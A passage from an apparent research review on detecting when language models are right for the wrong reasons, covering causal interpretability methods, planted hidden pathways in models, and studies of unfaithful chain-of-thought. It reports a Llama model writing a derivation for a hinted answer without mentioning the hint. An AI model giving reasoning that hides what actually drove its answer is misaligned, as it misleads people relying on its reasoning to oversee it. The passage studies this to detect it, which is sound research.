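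Besides counterfactual simulation, they tested value probing, also proposed by Huang and colleagues. This method trains a linear classifier to read the verdict from the located directions and treats the classifier's confidence as a sign that the verdict is right. The table gives the average AUROC for predicting whether a verdict was right.

| Method | Qwen, same language | Qwen, new language | gpt-oss, same language | gpt-oss, new language |
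|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.542 | 0.536 |
| Probe on all activations | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.774 | 0.668 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.759 | 0.728 | 0.808 | 0.691 |
| Value probing | 0.758 | 0.728 | 0.713 | 0.646 |

The causal methods were clearly more robust on Qwen, but neither was significantly better than the best alternative on gpt-oss. They also failed when the kind of programming task changed. After training on algorithmic puzzles, all the trained predictors for Qwen scored below 0.5 on practical tasks that use software libraries. Much of the causal methods' success under language shift came from recognising problems on which the model's verdicts were unreliable. When Campos and colleagues compared only verdicts on programs for the same problem, the AUROC for Qwen fell to about 0.62.

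In some layers of gpt-oss, interventions on the located directions produced the intended verdict 91% to 95% of the time. But value probing on those directions predicted whether a verdict was right no better than on random directions. A variable can control an answer without indicating whether the answer is sound, because it also controls lucky and mistaken answers.

Many of the right verdicts could be lucky. The models' accuracy, averaged equally over correct and faulty programs, ranged from 57% to 74%. If every wrong verdict came from a coin toss, about three quarters of the right verdicts would be lucky at 57% accuracy, and about a third at 74%. Campos and colleagues trained DAS only on right verdicts, assuming that these reflected a systematic computation. If many were lucky, the method had the same problem as a trusted set that contains coincidentally right answers.

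### Testing only the right answers

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) announces a competition whose target is closer to the one needed here. Entrants are given a mathematical problem, a language model that solved it correctly, and a type of change to the problem. They must predict whether the model will still be right on altered versions, using its activations, its output probabilities or other signals. The organisers label a right answer as not robust if the model fails on most of the altered versions.

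Mathematicians create these versions by writing a short program for each problem that solves it for any suitable numbers. One problem asks for a length in a triangle, and its program calculates the new answer when the sides change. The organisers planned about 1,200 labelled cases for training and 240 for testing, from 180 problems and at least eight models. They leave out cases where the model's original answer is unreliable or its failures on the altered versions are inconsistent.

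Two simple methods had limited success at the task. On a sample with one model, a probe on the model's activations was right about 58% of the time (±7.5 points), and a classifier based on the model's confidence while reasoning was right about 69% (±10.1 points), compared with 50% for guessing. The organisers scheduled the final results for December 2026.

The labels come from a kind of swap test, so they share its limitations. A model that used a sound method may make an arithmetic mistake if the new numbers make the problem harder. A model may also pass because its faulty method works on all the altered versions. Still, the model's original answer is right in every competition case, so an entrant can't succeed just by detecting wrong answers.

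### Interventions that succeed through the wrong pathway

Interchange interventions can also give the expected answer for the wrong reason. The copied state may be one the network never reaches on a real input. In the price task, for instance, an experimenter can combine "not above the lower limit" from one question with "not below the upper limit" from another, although no price can fail both checks. Such a state may activate normally inactive parts of the network, which may then produce the expected answer.

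In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether researchers can recognise these cases. They planted hidden pathways in four language models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. Each pathway had 24 artificial units with an activation of

*a*(*x*) = max(0, *u* · *x* − *b*),

where *x* is the internal state at a later layer and *u* is a direction in it. They set *b* above the highest value of *u* · *x* on any of the ordinary test prompts. The pathway was therefore silent on all of them and could become active only when an intervention pushed the state beyond its usual range.

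The model had to choose "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that" in one task, and "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet" in the other. For every successful intervention, Liu and Chen switched off the planted pathway. If the answer changed, the intervention had succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

They first tried to identify these cases by measuring how far the altered state was from normal ones. On the pronoun task, the distance to the nearest normal state and a related distance had AUROCs between 0.21 and 0.46 across all models and pathway types. These are worse than chance because the wrong-mechanism successes tended to be closer to normal states than the genuine successes were. On the verb task, the AUROCs for both distances were below chance in two of the four models and close to chance in the others.

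Liu and Chen suggest a plausible explanation but did not test it. Half of the planted units were meant to reinforce an answer, so a small, ordinary-looking change to the state could be enough to change the decision. A genuine success often needed a larger change because it lacked this reinforcement. Restricting the comparison to successful interventions probably also affected the result. When unsuccessful ones were included, nearest-neighbour distance did better than chance at identifying cases where the pathway supplied most of the evidence for the model's answer.

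A test of what happens after the intervention worked better. It records the range of each later neuron's activity on normal prompts with the same answer, forces the neurons to stay within those ranges, and measures how much support for the answer disappears. If *D* is the difference between the two answers' logits after the intervention, *D*′ the difference once the neurons are restricted, and *M* the typical size of the difference on normal prompts, the score is

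max(0, sign(*D*) × (*D* − *D*′)) / *M*.

For example, if the intervention gives a difference of 5, the restriction reduces it to 1, and 4 is typical, the score is 1. The table compares this test with the nearest-neighbour distance on the pronoun task. In the "visible" case, the pathway pushed 64 neurons and could move them outside their normal ranges. In the "hidden" case, it pushed 128 neurons but kept each within its normal range, so only their combination was unusual.

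| Model | Distance, visible | Restriction, visible | Distance, hidden | Restriction, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.35 | 0.87 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.44 | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.31 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.39 |

Another version of the test first moves the later activity towards the nearest normal combinations. It raised the hidden-pathway scores of the two Pythia models to 0.85 and 0.73 but left Qwen's at 0.48.

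When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with visible pathways, between 81% and 100% of its successes on the pronoun task depended mainly on those pathways. A high interchange intervention accuracy therefore doesn't prove that DAS has located the model's algorithm, because it can come from a mechanism that the model never normally uses. In GPT-2, penalising unusual activity in later layers cut the share of successes that depended mainly on the visible pathways from nearly all to under 5%.

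In models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied heavily on neurons outside their normal range. This is only partly reassuring, because the same check flagged at most 2.6% of the successes that used a hidden pathway.

The study shows that a state can look normal while the answer depends on the wrong mechanism, but all these results concern interventions, not natural inputs. The planted pathways were inactive on every ordinary test prompt, so none of the models' normal right answers depended on them. The study therefore doesn't measure how well distance would identify coincidentally right answers to real questions. Distance-based detectors did much better than chance on several of the two-rule tasks described earlier.

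### When a written reason is not the route

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. A model may write a convincing argument for an answer it reached another way, so reading its reasoning, which seems like a simpler check, may not show how it reached the answer.

*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) gives an example in which Llama-3.1-8B answered E to a multiple-choice mathematics problem whose correct answer was B. When the prompt included a user's hint that the answer was B, the model wrote a coherent derivation of B and never mentioned the hint. A reader who saw only the second response would have no reason to suspect that the hint had influenced it.

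The hint works like a shortcut that happens to match the label. Removing it is a swap test, and in this case the answer changed. A single response isn't conclusive, because the model's answers also vary by chance. Angdembay and colleagues gave a model problems of this kind again without the hint, and it solved 59% of them.

The written steps may still affect the answer, since the model reads its own text as it continues. But if the hint led the model to write those steps, the text omits the reason the model argued for B.

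### Detecting unfaithful reasons behind right answers

Angdembay and colleagues also compared ways of detecting unfaithful reasoning, using a benchmark of responses from four language models. Human annotators had judged whether the written reasoning led to the answer or only justified it afterwards. Of 789 responses with right answers, they labelled 682 as faithful and 107 as after-the-fact justifications.

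The best detector was GPT-4o-mini, one of the four models, prompted to rate each response without seeing the correct answer. It separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.830 among right answers. Among wrong answers, where it had to separate honest mistakes from unfaithful reasoning, its AUROC was 0.679. Leaving out the responses GPT-4o-mini had written itself hardly changed these results.

A standard automatic measure did worse than chance. It deletes one written step at a time and averages the change in the probability of the answer:

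(1/*T*) Σᵢ |*P*(answer | all steps) − *P*(answer | all steps except *i*)|,

where *T* is the number of steps. A high value is supposed to show that the answer depends on the reasoning, and so that the reasoning is faithful. Among right answers, the AUROC was 0.333, because the after-the-fact justifications usually had higher values. The researchers' explanation is that a model that can solve a problem can recover the answer when a step is missing, whereas a justification built around a given answer falls apart without one of its steps.

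The prompted judge's score of 0.830 measures agreement with people who read the text, not with a known internal process. If a hint led a model to write a flawless derivation, the annotators and the judge could both mistake it for faithful reasoning. Instructing models to produce examples doesn't easily solve this problem. Angdembay and colleagues told models to justify a given answer and trained probes to recognise the internal activity. The probes worked on other instructed examples but not on the responses that people had labelled.

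Reasoning can also be visibly flawed and still lead to the right answer. Imran and Bulathwela (2026), in *Catching The Correct Answer Trap*, found that such flaws are harder to notice than those that lead to a wrong answer, which is itself a clue that something went wrong. They had the language model Gemini 3 Flash check 400 mathematics solutions written by other models, all with errors in their reasoning. It detected the flawed reasoning in 93.5% of the 200 solutions with a wrong final answer but only 83% of the 200 with a right one.

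*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports that 50% to 69% of the right answers from three small language models came with flawed reasoning. The paper counts reasoning as flawed when it falls below a threshold on the paper's own score, so the figures depend on that threshold. They also don't show how many answers would have changed if the flaw had been corrected.

Imran and Bulathwela mainly studied students, whose answers make the coincidence easy to see. Asked for (−8) − (−5), a student might reason that 8 minus 5 is 3 and that the negative signs make the answer −3, which is correct even though the rule is wrong. Experts had labelled 343 of 20,964 student responses as right answers with flawed reasoning, and 71% of these came from two types of question. Gemini detected 84% of a test sample of such responses, but at the rate they naturally occur, it would raise about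 four false alarms for every one it correctly flagged.

The researchers advise question writers to check whether a common mistake gives the right answer and to change the numbers if it does. Asking for (−5) − (−8) would expose this student's rule, which again gives −3 instead of the correct 3.
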